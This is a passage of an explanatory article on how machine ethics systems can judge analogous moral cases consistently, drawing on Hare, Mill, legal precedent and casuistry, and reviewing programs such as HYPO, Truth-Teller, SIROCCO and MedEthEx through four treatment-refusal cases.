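# Consistency of Moral Judgments Across Analogous Cases in Machine Ethics Systems

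## What it means to treat analogous cases alike

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with computer systems that can judge moral questions or act on such judgments. Some of these systems advise a person who describes a dilemma, and others choose an action themselves. Both kinds encounter far more cases than their designers can settle beforehand, so they have to extend verdicts, such as "respect the choice" or "override it", from settled cases to unsettled ones. Designers therefore need an account of when two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about this long before anyone tried to program it, and much of the work in machine ethics borrows from them.

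Four cases from medicine give the question something definite to work on. In each, a competent adult refuses a treatment that would work.

- Case 1: the illness harms only the patient.
- Case 2: the illness is also contagious, and it endangers neighbours who have not agreed to the risk.
- Case 3: the illness is contagious, but the people at risk are adults who have agreed to it.
- Case 4: the illness endangers only the patient, and without treatment it will kill him.

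We assume that the doctors should respect the refusal in Case 1 and override it in Case 2, and we leave Cases 3 and 4 open. A reader who would decide Case 1 differently can still follow the argument, because it concerns what else a judge who accepts both verdicts should conclude.

### Universalizability

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Freedom and reason* (1963), gave the best-known modern version of the demand that like cases receive like verdicts, which he called universalizability. He held that anyone who passes a moral verdict on one case is committed to the same verdict on any case that is like it, either exactly or in the relevant respects. To judge the second case differently, they must point to a relevant difference, meaning one that justifies the change of verdict. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, traces the thesis to Hare's view that moral qualities depend on other qualities.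 An action is good because of something else about it, so it makes no sense to say that two actions are alike in every other respect but only one is good.

Hare illustrated the idea with a story about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B wants to say "I ought to put A into prison". If he means "ought" morally, he accepts a principle that applies to everyone in his position, and C is in the same position toward B. So B must also accept "Let C put me into prison". He can't sincerely accept that, so he has to give up his original judgment. The argument works even if C is imaginary.

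Hare thought B would most likely try to avoid this conclusion by claiming that the two debts differ, perhaps because A is idle and B merely unlucky. Under Hare's test, B may count a property as relevant only if he would also count it when the roles are reversed and other people have it. This rules out "because it's me" and much other special pleading. In Case 2, a patient who wants his refusal respected must also say what should happen if his neighbour refuses treatment and he is the one at risk. Most people would hesitate to say that the neighbour's refusal should be respected. The test has much less force in Case 1, because the only other person with a stake in the patient's choice is the doctor who wants to treat him.

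Hare himself said that universalizability is a thesis of logic and that nothing substantially moral follows from it. His distinction between universal and general principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* ranks as the most important of his indisputable contributions, helps explain why. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and general if it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "Always tell the truth", though far more specific. A judge can therefore meet Hare's requirement with a principle tailored to a handful of cases. He could respect the refusals of left-handed patients and override those of right-handed ones, provided he stuck to this whichever hand he wrote with himself. That would be absurd but not contradictory. Hare used the word "fanatic" for someone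 who holds to a principle even against his own interests, such as a debtor who really thinks debtors belong in prison. In 1963 he conceded that the argument did not work against such a person.

The philosopher Don Locke thought the thesis meant only that cases are alike unless they are different. That seems a little harsh, because role reversal does rule out differences that a person stops citing as soon as somebody else benefits from them. But the differences that remain depend on what the judge is willing to accept, and two sincere judges may accept different things.

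Alasdair MacIntyre raised a different objection, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that the student might decide he ought to go without holding that everyone in his position ought to go, and that this would still be a moral decision. According to Lemasters, Locke replied that the student can think the opposite choice wrong without blaming the person who makes it. Whoever is right, the objection has less force for a system that judges other people's refusals, because the student is deciding for himself.

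### Self-regarding risk, third-party cost and consent

If logic doesn't supply the difference between Case 1 and Case 2, the usual candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person should be free to carry out his opinions "at his own cost", but that society may control acts that harm others without justifiable cause. He granted that people given this freedom will make mistakes, but thought it a much greater evil to let others force their idea of a man's good on him. On this view, Case 1 involves a self-regarding risk, which falls only on the person who chooses to take it, while Case 2 involves a third-party cost, a harm or risk that falls on someone else.

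Mill put inside the protected sphere any conduct that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived" consent, which would group Case 3 with Case 1. But the consent in Case 3 may not meet those conditions. A wife who depends on the patient's income may not be free to object, and neighbours who heard from him that the illness was mild have not agreed to the risk they actually face. If one of the adults in Case 3 goes shopping, the people in the queue have not consented, and the doctors face the same situation as in Case 2.

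Mill's harm principle seems to settle Case 4 easily. Death is a far worse harm than a limp, but it still falls on the person making the choice, so the doctors should respect his refusal. Someone who would let a man neglect his knee but would not let him die has to hold that the size of a harm to oneself can count against a choice, or perhaps that it matters whether the patient will live to change his mind. Both views are defensible, but the harm principle includes neither.

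The standard objection to Mill is that few risks are purely self-regarding. The patient in Case 1 takes up a hospital bed and misses work, and the one in Case 4 may leave children without a parent. Mill anticipated this objection. He limited his claim to conduct that affects only the agent "directly, and in the first instance", and admitted that whatever affects a man may affect others through him. This preserves the distinction, but someone must then decide which effects count as direct. The designer of a computer program has to make that decision explicitly. Suppose the designer includes a feature, a morally relevant property that the system represents, called "harms others", and allows only the values yes and no. If the missed work is enough for a yes, Case 1 and Case 2 get the same value. If the designer allows degrees, the program needs a threshold, and neither Hare nor Mill provides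 one.

### Two ways to be inconsistent

A judge can go wrong by giving different verdicts without a relevant difference, such as respecting one patient's refusal in Case 1 but overriding another's when the patients differ only in accent. He can also go wrong by giving the same verdict despite a relevant difference. For example, he might respect the refusal in Case 2 as he did in Case 1, on the grounds that competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies.

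Universalizability rules out only the first mistake, since the second involves no contradiction. A system that answered "respect" to every case would never treat like cases differently, and it would get a perfect score on any test that checked only for that. Showing that it had made an error would require arguing that danger to unwilling neighbours matters, a moral claim that needs its own defence. The first mistake is also easier to test for. A tester can change the patient's name and see whether the verdict changes, which is a fairly safe experiment because hardly anyone thinks names matter. Sensible people disagree about whether the verdict should change between Case 2 and Case 3.

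A feature that makes no moral difference in one pair of cases may make a large one in another. Shelly Kagan named the mistake of overlooking this the "additive fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* discusses a pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels in which a greedy man finds his young cousin unconscious in the bath and stands to inherit if the boy dies. In one version he turns on the tap. In the other the water is already running, and he waits. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two and concluded that the general distinction between killing and letting die carries no moral weight. That inference assumes the distinction carries the same weight in every case. A judge could make the same mistake with the treatment-refusal cases. If the judge decided that severity changes nothing between Case 1 and Case 4, because the patient alone bears it, it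 wouldn't follow that severity changes nothing in Case 2, where the neighbours might catch a cold or something fatal.

Kagan concluded that anyone who reasons from cases needs some theory of how features interact. Particularists, who hold that moral reasons need no basis in general principles, would resist that conclusion.

### Applying a rule and comparing two cases

Courts face the same problem whenever they use a precedent, a decided case that guides or binds later decisions. The legal philosopher Katharina Stevens distinguished two accounts of how judges do this, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) used her distinction in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* to examine computer models of legal reasoning. In the first account, the judge draws a rule from the precedent alone, then checks whether the new case meets the rule's conditions. In the second, the judge considers both cases together and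 looks for similarities and differences between them.

The rule-application account clearly explains how an earlier decision constrains a later one, but it gives a judge no way to propose an exception that nobody has written down yet. The comparison account handles exceptions well because the judge is already looking for differences. It has more trouble explaining why a precedent binds her at all, since she can always find some difference. Stevens thought both accounts could be repaired.

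In the medical cases, the first might yield the rule "respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment" from Case 1. Case 2 meets every condition of that rule, but its stipulated verdict is "override". Lawyers deal with this by distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, borrows two limits on the practice from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The judge may change the earlier rule only by adding a condition to it, and the changed rule must still justify the earlier result. The following four rules stay within those limits and fit both stipulated verdicts.

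| A competent adult's refusal stands unless… | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it endangers someone else | respect | override | override | respect |
| it endangers someone who has not agreed | respect | override | respect | respect |
| it endangers someone else, or will kill the patient | respect | override | override | override |
| it endangers someone who has not agreed, or will kill the patient | respect | override | respect | override |

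The table contains every possible pair of verdicts on Cases 3 and 4, so a judge who accepts the two precedents and obeys both limits can still decide the open cases however she likes. Logicians have since defined exactly when a set of precedents is consistent, but no such definition is enough to determine whether consent or death ought to matter.

Comparing the cases directly doesn't settle Case 3 if the judge only counts resemblances. Case 3 resembles Case 2 in that an infection passes between people, and Case 1 in that nobody runs a risk he hasn't accepted. As Paulo points out, two cases may share a thousand properties and still call for different verdicts if none of those properties is morally relevant. Comparison does have a practical advantage if Case 3 comes first. Suppose the judge respects the refusal there and writes a rule about competent adults without mentioning that the people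 at risk had agreed. Case 2 then fits the rule, but she should not apply it, because the people at risk in Case 2 have not agreed. Stevens's checklist for comparison explicitly counts a relevant difference whichever of the two cases has the extra property.

Both methods require someone to have already picked out what is relevant. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this the weak point of the computer models, most of which start from cases already reduced to a list of factors, which are features that always count for one side. Much of the real argument in court happens before that point. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the Supreme Court of California let a mother claim damages for the distress of seeing a car kill her child, and told courts to consider, among other things, how closely the claimant was related to the victim. Stevens asked about a kindergarten teacher who witnesses such an accident.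 Like a mother, she may love the child because she has looked after him, but she has many children in her charge and her care is less intimate. Juliet's nurse in Shakespeare, who seems more attached to Juliet than Juliet's own mother is, comes much closer to a mother. Once a court has decided how these people compare, the rest of its reasoning is routine.

Case 3 raises this kind of question, because someone must decide whether a lodger who stays on after learning of the illness "agrees" in the same way as someone who signs a form. If a program receives "agreed: yes" as an input, that decision has already been made for it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon judged in 2019 that programs were unlikely ever to manage this step in novel situations, because it would take a catalogue of common-sense knowledge, about teachers, mothers and much else, too large for anyone to realistically build. They made this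 forecast before large language models began picking up a good deal of such knowledge from ordinary text.

### How a clash comes to light, and which verdict gives way

Moral philosophy has its own tradition of working from precedents. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, describes casuistry as an ancient art of resolving moral dilemmas by reasoning about cases, with its "golden age" in the late Middle Ages. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived interest in it with a 1988 book. The casuist starts from paradigm cases, whose verdicts people regard as settled, and asks which of them a new case most resembles. For example, a casuist might ask whether a surrogate motherhood contract is more like hiring a babysitter or paying a prostitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, there is little useful to say about how to choose between competing analogies. The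 method is attractive because people who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases, which gives them somewhere to start.

But settled verdicts can conflict, and then one of them must be given up. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar try to describe how this happens in an account they call moral consistency reasoning. Their main example is a true story from the Second World War, which Paulo retells. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapses half dead at a family's door. They begin to nurse him, but the Germans will murder the whole household if they find him, and the mother reluctantly concludes that the family must give him up. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius revolts her, and she can find no relevant difference between the two young men, so she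 changes her mind about Jan.

Her two verdicts concerned different people, so they did not strictly contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar describe a practical inconsistency, which arises when two responses to similar cases would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were one and the same. For example, a person cannot both shelter a fugitive and hand him over.

Comparing analogous cases can be broken into five steps, which Paulo illustrates with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save a new suit. Many of them also think it acceptable to spend money on luxuries when the same money would feed a starving child abroad. People first reach these verdicts quickly and by feeling. Thinking more slowly, a person notices that the cases look alike while his verdicts differ, and he considers a possible difference, such as distance.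 He then checks whether he feels that distance in itself matters. If he doesn't, he now feels the conflict he had only noticed before, and he wants to resolve it. He can revise the less tenable verdict, or he can propose another difference and test it with a new case. Perhaps the duty is weaker abroad because so many others could help. Singer responded by imagining idle bystanders around the pond. The duty to rescue the child seems to remain, so the person rejects that difference too.

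The same steps apply to Case 3. A doctor's first impulse may be to override the refusal, because contagion alarms her. Then she notices that, as in Case 1, everyone at risk has accepted the risk. She wonders whether the difference is harm to other people, and tests this idea on two boxers who injure each other by agreement. She wouldn't stop the fight, so she must either respect the refusal in Case 3 or find something about infection that boxing lacks. An obvious candidate is that an infection can reach people who never agreed. To test that, she needs another case, perhaps a household on an island that no one else visits.

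The account explains how people notice a clash much better than it explains which verdict they should change. Marius's mother was surer about her son than about the stranger, so she changed her verdict on the stranger. She would have been just as consistent if she had concluded that a family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. Confidence is a doubtful guide to which verdict should change, because it can come from affection or loyalty. Paulo observes that the comparison might not have moved the family if they hadn't seen Jan as a fellow Norwegian, although one can then ask whether it was right to treat him as an outsider in the first place. Campbell and Kumar themselves acknowledge that the psychological evidence for the model is tentative. A designer who wants a program to reason this way also can't rely on discomfort to reveal a clash, so she has to give the program a way to detect clashes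 and a ranking of how firmly it should hold each verdict.

Paulo accepts the model for pairs of similar cases but finds it too narrow for the rest of moral life, since most moral problems don't come in pairs. Sartre's student, for example, doesn't face two conflicting verdicts. Both of his options are good, but he can't take both, and the model can't help him even identify his question. Even where the model applies, it shows only that two verdicts are incompatible. Once one is dropped, the reasoning ends and provides nothing to use in the next case.

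His revision, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, adds the methods of a common-law court. The reasoner describes the case, states the moral question it raises, and reasons to a tentative rule that answers it. She decides the case by that rule and can then apply it to later cases. If it fits one of them badly, she may narrow it within Raz's two limits. Campbell and Kumar's procedure remains as a check on whether two cases really are alike. For Marius's mother, the resulting rule is roughly that a family may run the risk if this is necessary to help someone in unprovoked danger and there is a considerable chance that no one in the family will have to die for it.

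Such rules make a reasoner more predictable, but they depend heavily on how the reasoner first describes the case, as Paulo acknowledges. Handing Jan over was wrong if his arrival is a case about helping people in danger, but it might have been right if the case is about protecting one's family. Case 2 has the same ambiguity. A doctor who describes it as a patient declining treatment has Case 1 as her nearest precedent, while one who describes it as a man exposing his neighbours to disease may never think of Case 1.

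## Programs that compared moral cases, 1990s to 2003

In the programs of the 1990s that compared moral cases, a person read each dilemma, decided who was involved and which reasons were relevant, and entered this information as symbols. The program then identified similarities and differences between two such descriptions. Bruce McLaren built two of these programs, first Truth-Teller, with Kevin Ashley, and later SIROCCO. Both belong to a line of research that began with HYPO, a program for legal disputes that Ashley had developed with Edwina Rissland.

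### Arguing from cases in HYPO

HYPO handles disputes about trade secrets, in which a plaintiff claims that a rival has misused confidential information. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, based it on the idea that a court decides a case because of some facts and in spite of others, so its decision ranks the first group above the second. If a later case has a similar combination of facts, a lawyer can cite the earlier one as a reason for the same result.

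HYPO describes the facts of a case using dimensions. Each dimension is one way of looking at a dispute, with conditions for when it applies and a scale from strong to weak. On one dimension, the plaintiff's claim is weaker the more outsiders he told the secret. Many later programs instead use factors, which a case either has or lacks. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, trace factors to CATO, a descendant of HYPO that taught law students to argue from precedents.

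Given a new dispute, HYPO lists the dimensions that apply and retrieves the precedents that share some of them. It ranks one precedent above another if the first shares every dimension the second does and at least one more. If each precedent shares a dimension with the new case that the other doesn't, neither outranks the other, and each offers a separate way to argue.

Ashley and Rissland's example comes from *Crown Industries v. Kawneer* (1971), a dispute about hydraulic power packs for automatic doors. Crown accused Kawneer of copying its design, but Crown had already sold the packs to five shops and discussed them with outsiders. HYPO produces an argument in three steps.

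1. For Kawneer, it cites *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had disclosed its secret to outsiders and lost.
2. For Crown, it replies that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown only seven. It adds *Data General*, where the plaintiff had told 6,000 people and still won.
3. For Kawneer again, it answers that the people in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and the people Crown told had not.

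The second step compares two cases by degree along a dimension they share, and the third identifies a dimension that only one of them has. HYPO can also test hypothetical changes to the facts. If the outsiders had promised Crown to keep quiet, *Data General* would be closer to Crown's case than *Midland-Ross* is, and Crown's position would be much stronger. Case 3 likewise differs from Case 2 by a single fact about what other people agreed to.

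The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is encouraging, though one match is not much evidence. In any case, HYPO was meant to help people argue. Ashley and Rissland wrote that its recommendations must always be viewed "as presenting alternatives". Rissland and colleagues point out that the doctrine of precedent requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but doesn't define similarity, which can depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome he wants. Crown's lawyer can use any distinction that might persuade a judge, but the judge has to work out which distinctions are relevant differences, and HYPO gives her the arguments of both sides.

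### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, applied case comparison to dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. They drew on the revival of casuistry in medical ethics, particularly a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. In Strong's procedure, the reasoner lists the principles and duties that apply, the available options, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each option, she then finds a paradigm case in which that option would be right, and she asks which paradigm her own case most resembles. Truth-Teller does only the comparison that this last step requires, so a person must choose the two cases and draw the conclusion.

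Each description names the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. It also records their relationships, using a catalogue of about 80 kinds, from family ties to those between seller and customer. It then lists the possible actions and the reasons for each. The reasons form a hierarchy under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these headings on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book about lying.

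One of their published comparisons involves a young lawyer, Victor, and a children's baseball coach, Terry. Victor's client needs a complex transaction that Victor has never handled, and he must decide whether to admit his inexperience. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to report it. The program receives roughly the following:

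| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Who would hear the truth | his client | the league authority |
| Reasons to tell | the client's right to information about what he is buying; the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | fairness to the other teams under the rules; an example of honesty for the children |
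| Reasons to keep silent | money; professional status | a competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

Truth-Teller first aligns the two cases. Victor's two duties of disclosure differ from Terry's duty to uphold the rules of a game, but all three come under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program matches them at that level. Nothing in Victor's case corresponds to Terry's reason of setting an example for the children, so the program marks that reason as a difference.

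Next it qualifies the reasons, which means adding labels that bear on their strength. A lawyer and his client have a relationship of high trust and high duty, whereas a coach and the players on other teams have an average one. Other labels record whether a reason is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how critical the consequences are. One such principle holds that a professional on whom others depend should disclose his inexperience. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of these conditions holds:

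- X is more critical than Y.
- X rates higher than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none.

Under the second condition, neither reason is stronger if each has an advantage over the other, so the program doesn't have to weigh a little more trust against a little less altruism. Under the first, more serious consequences are enough to make a reason stronger. As printed, the two conditions can conflict. If X is more critical, Y involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal, the first condition makes X stronger and the second makes Y stronger, unless criticality is also one of the qualities compared in the second.

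In the third phase, which McLaren and Ashley call marshaling, the program selects which similarities and differences to report. It assigns the pair of cases to one of five types, according to whether they share reasons for both options, for only one or for none, and whether their consequences are equally critical. The Victor and Terry cases share reasons both for telling and for keeping silent, so the program presents their similarities first and then their differences. The last phase turns the selected material into English.

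The published text first describes the dilemmas as similar, because both men have a reason of fairness to tell the truth and a reason of benefit to keep silent. It then gives an argument that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth, because his client trusts him and he owes his client more. The argument that Terry has the stronger basis makes four points: he would set children an example, the advantage he would give up is probably small, ethical principles support all his reasons for honesty, and none of those reasons is selfish. The last two points do not hold for Victor, because one of his reasons is the hope of goodwill.

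That treatment of goodwill is strange. If Victor had no chance of earning goodwill, he would have one less reason to be honest, yet the program would rate his case for honesty higher relative to Terry's. The labels seem to measure how admirable a person's motives are rather than whether he ought to speak.

Truth-Teller's output changes considerably when it compares Victor with Josh. Josh's neighbour is the last surviving ex-wife of a murderer, who has asked Josh where she lives. The program reports that the two dilemmas are difficult to compare because a life is at stake in only one of them. It lists the reasons in each but doesn't argue that either man has the better case for telling the truth.

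### How ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade 20 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. They mixed in two comparisons written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew that some texts came from a program and some from people, but not which or how many. In a second experiment, the graders scored five comparisons that all involved Victor. These are the mean scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

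| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 comparisons by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 comparisons by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller's 5 comparisons with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker of the two human texts on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley concluded that Truth-Teller was "somewhat successful". They admitted that two human texts were too few, and that the people and the program had not compared the same pairs of cases. They thought scores rose in the second experiment partly because graders could see the program's sensitivity to context more easily when one case stayed fixed. They also thanked five people for taking part in the evaluation, including Carson Strong, who may have been a stricter judge than most but was not an outsider, since his procedure had helped inspire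 the program.

The written criticism is more useful than the grades. Several ethicists complained that the program treated the facts as fixed and did not explore what would follow if they were different, although HYPO had done this for trade secrets years earlier. They also tended to doubt the more abstract matches. One questioned why the program should group professional status with financial gain merely because both are benefits. McLaren and Ashley wondered whether the hierarchy needed more specific headings or whether people prefer exact matches when they think about ethics.

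### Truth-Teller's method applied to Cases 1 and 2

Truth-Teller covers only dilemmas about honesty, but its method is easy to apply to the treatment-refusal cases. The doctor is the person who decides, and she can respect the refusal or override it. In both cases, the patient's right to decide about his own body is a reason to respect it, and the harm the illness will do him is a reason to override it. Case 2 adds the danger to neighbours who have not agreed to it. The comparison would therefore list one shared reason on each side and one difference, and it would show that overriding has more support in Case 2 than in Case 1, though not necessarily enough to justify it. That list is consistent with respecting both refusals, overriding both, or giving the two stipulated verdicts. Only overriding in Case 1 and respecting the refusal in Case 2 would be hard to reconcile with it. Reaching a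 verdict requires a threshold for how much danger to neighbours outweighs the patient's right, and the program doesn't contain one.

The program might not report even the one difference. It matched two of Victor's reasons with one of Terry's because all three came under fairness. Harm to the patient and harm to the neighbours both come under avoiding harm, so it could match both harms in Case 2 with the single harm in Case 1 and report a shared reason. If the doctor is the decision-maker, the label for altruism would not separate the two harms, because neither falls on the doctor. If the patient is the decision-maker, protecting himself counts as selfish and protecting his neighbours as altruistic. Whether the program can detect the difference between a risk to the patient himself and harm to others may therefore depend on whom the user enters as the decision-maker.

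In Case 4 a life is at stake, so the program would probably treat it like Josh's dilemma and have trouble comparing it with Case 1, even though the two cases are alike under Mill's harm principle.

### How SIROCCO gives a principle its meaning

Truth-Teller requires the user to supply both cases. SIROCCO requires only the new one, a problem in engineering ethics, and retrieves past cases and provisions of a professional code that may help the user think about it. The past cases come from the Board of Ethical Review of the U.S. National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE, the board dates from 1954 and gives expert opinions on how the society's code applies to specific circumstances. Its seven members are all licensed engineers, and its collection now holds more than 650 opinions.

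Engineering codes of ethics are hard to apply mechanically. Suppose a code requires engineers to put public safety first. An engineer checking the structure of a block of flats notices faulty wiring, and the owner asks him to keep it to himself. The provision is clearly relevant, but he can't deduce from its wording whether he must warn the tenants. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles intensionally, by stating the conditions under which they apply, and then reason from them deductively.

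He found an alternative in the way experts explain their decisions. When a board applies a provision, it often says which facts made the provision apply. In the example, it might cite the facts that people were living in the flats, that the engineer knew about the wiring and that the owner refused to repair it. Each opinion adds another link between the provision and a set of facts. Together the links form an extensional definition, which conveys a term's meaning through its instances, much as people learn what "furniture" means from chairs and tables rather than from a formula.

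SIROCCO stores the facts of each case as a chronology of events, along with the provisions and earlier cases that the board connected to them. It first searches the whole collection quickly, then compares the promising cases more closely. McLaren hypothesized that the board's links and citations would help predict which provisions and past cases matter in a new problem.

McLaren tested SIROCCO against a version without the links between principles and facts. The full version made better predictions, which is good evidence that the links help, because the two versions were otherwise identical. SIROCCO also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. That result is harder to interpret, because SIROCCO had the advantage of case descriptions that people had already put into a structured form, which is work a text search doesn't require.

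A provision can be relevant to a problem without settling it. A good list for the engineer in the flats case would probably include his duty to the public and his duty to keep a client's confidences, and he would still have to choose between them. The list would also reflect the board's past decisions. If the board read a provision strictly in one decade and loosely in another, both readings would enter its extensional definition, which is made up of past uses. SIROCCO might help the user by retrieving the two opinions together, but the user couldn't tell from the definition which reading was mistaken.

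Past uses of a principle also do not determine how far it extends. If a medical board had applied a provision about danger to others only in Case 2, the program would probably return Case 2 to a user who entered Case 3, but the user would have to decide whether agreement makes a difference.

### McLaren's reasons for leaving the verdict to people

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes both programs as avoiding moral judgments and giving users information instead. They therefore have no verdicts of their own to keep consistent, and they don't require users to stick to their earlier ones. A doctor using Truth-Teller's method could compare Cases 1 and 2 on Monday and respect both refusals, then get the same comparison on Tuesday and override both.

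McLaren's later chapter, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), gives three reasons why ethical reasoning is hard to program. These reasons also support leaving the verdict to people, some more strongly than others.

The first is that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. SIROCCO addresses this problem, but a program, like a court, can reach a verdict without deduction. Rissland and colleagues describe IBP, a program that predicts which side will win a lawsuit. It breaks the dispute into issues, forms a hypothesis about who should win each one, and tests the hypothesis by trying to explain away past cases that went the other way. A prediction about a lawsuit is easier to check than a decision about what a doctor ought to do, because the court eventually rules. Still, IBP shows that comparing cases can produce a definite result.

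McLaren's second reason is that philosophers don't agree on an ethical theory, and that no theory is easy to compute without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Advisory programs have this problem too. Somebody had to choose Truth-Teller's four headings and decide that status and money belong under the same one, and those choices affected what the user read. An advisory program at least displays its reasons, so a user who knows the subject can object to a bad one, as the ethicists did. The same error would be harder to spot if the program gave only a verdict.

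The third reason is that moral beliefs vary widely among people, nobody fully understands them, and they are often tied to religion. That is a serious objection to a machine that imposes one set of beliefs on everyone. But it also means that leaving verdicts to people can produce the inconsistency that Hare's requirement forbids. Two doctors with different beliefs could read the same list of reasons about Case 3 and reach different verdicts, one respecting her patient's refusal and the other overriding her patient's. The second patient could fairly ask what he had done differently. Hare's requirement binds each doctor only to her own verdicts, so a hospital that wanted to treat its patients alike would have to compare the doctors' verdicts with one another, which neither program was designed to do.

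A stronger argument for keeping the programs as advisers is that they can use only the facts someone has entered. Victor may have a senior colleague who would supervise the transaction, which would let him offer his client something better than an admission of inexperience. If nobody entered that fact, Truth-Teller can't suggest the colleague, but Victor can think of him while reading the output.

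Advice is useful only to someone who has time to consider it. Victor can wait a day before deciding, and an engineer can usually spend an afternoon reading old opinions. A passenger in an automated car has no time to read a list of reasons before a crash, so the car's designers must either decide in advance what the car should do or give it a way to reach a decision.

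## Principles learned from ethicists' verdicts, 2004 to 2018

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted machines that could make ethical decisions themselves. They thought a computer could work out the exact conditions under which an ethical principle applies, as long as ethicists agreed on the right answer in enough particular cases. McLaren had doubted that anyone could state those conditions.

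Their first program, JEREMY, did not learn. It dates from 2004, according to the project's website, Machine Ethics, and uses Jeremy Bentham's calculation, in which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that the user lists everyone an action would affect, then rates each person's pleasure from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies each person's two numbers, adds the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

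The arithmetic is easy, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. It also gives the wrong answer in Case 1 when the patient would suffer more from the illness than from unwanted treatment, because JEREMY would then recommend overriding the refusal. In Case 2 it would at least count the neighbours, since each of them gets a separate entry, but it would add their suffering to the patient's without distinguishing between them.

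### Ross's duties and how to rank them

The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties rather than one. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross suggested seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. He listed doing good and avoiding harm separately because avoiding harm is the stronger duty, which explains why it seems wrong to kill one person to save five.

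Ross advised using intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people do whatever they like and then claim that the duty supporting their choice was the most important. In their view, an acceptable theory must meet four conditions. It must never make the same action in the same circumstances both right and wrong, it must give an answer in every dilemma, people must be able to follow it, and its answers must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Without a procedure for settling conflicts, Ross's list of duties can fail all four.

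They looked for that procedure in reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of going back and forth between principles and verdicts on particular cases until the two fit. Ethicists supply cases in which duties conflict but the right answer is agreed, and a learning program finds a principle that fits those answers. The ethicists then test the principle on more cases, and the program revises it if they disagree with the results.

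### MedEthEx and the patient who says no

Anderson and colleagues first tried this in MedEthEx, an advisory program for health-care workers. Its dilemma is close to the treatment-refusal cases. A competent adult has refused a treatment his doctor recommends, and the doctor must either accept the decision as final or try again to change his mind. The doctor cannot force the treatment on him, so "try again" is much milder than "override".

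The program considers three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Scores for each duty run from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the fullest satisfaction. For autonomy, trying again to persuade the patient scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the doctor believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. To make a fully autonomous decision, the patient must understand his situation and be free enough from outside pressure and from internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

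The program learned from four cases. Each row of the table gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, so a negative number means that the wrong action scored higher on that duty.

| The patient refuses… | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
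| a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about it | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| simple surgery on a large facial growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

From these cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet any of these conditions:

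- autonomy is at least 3;
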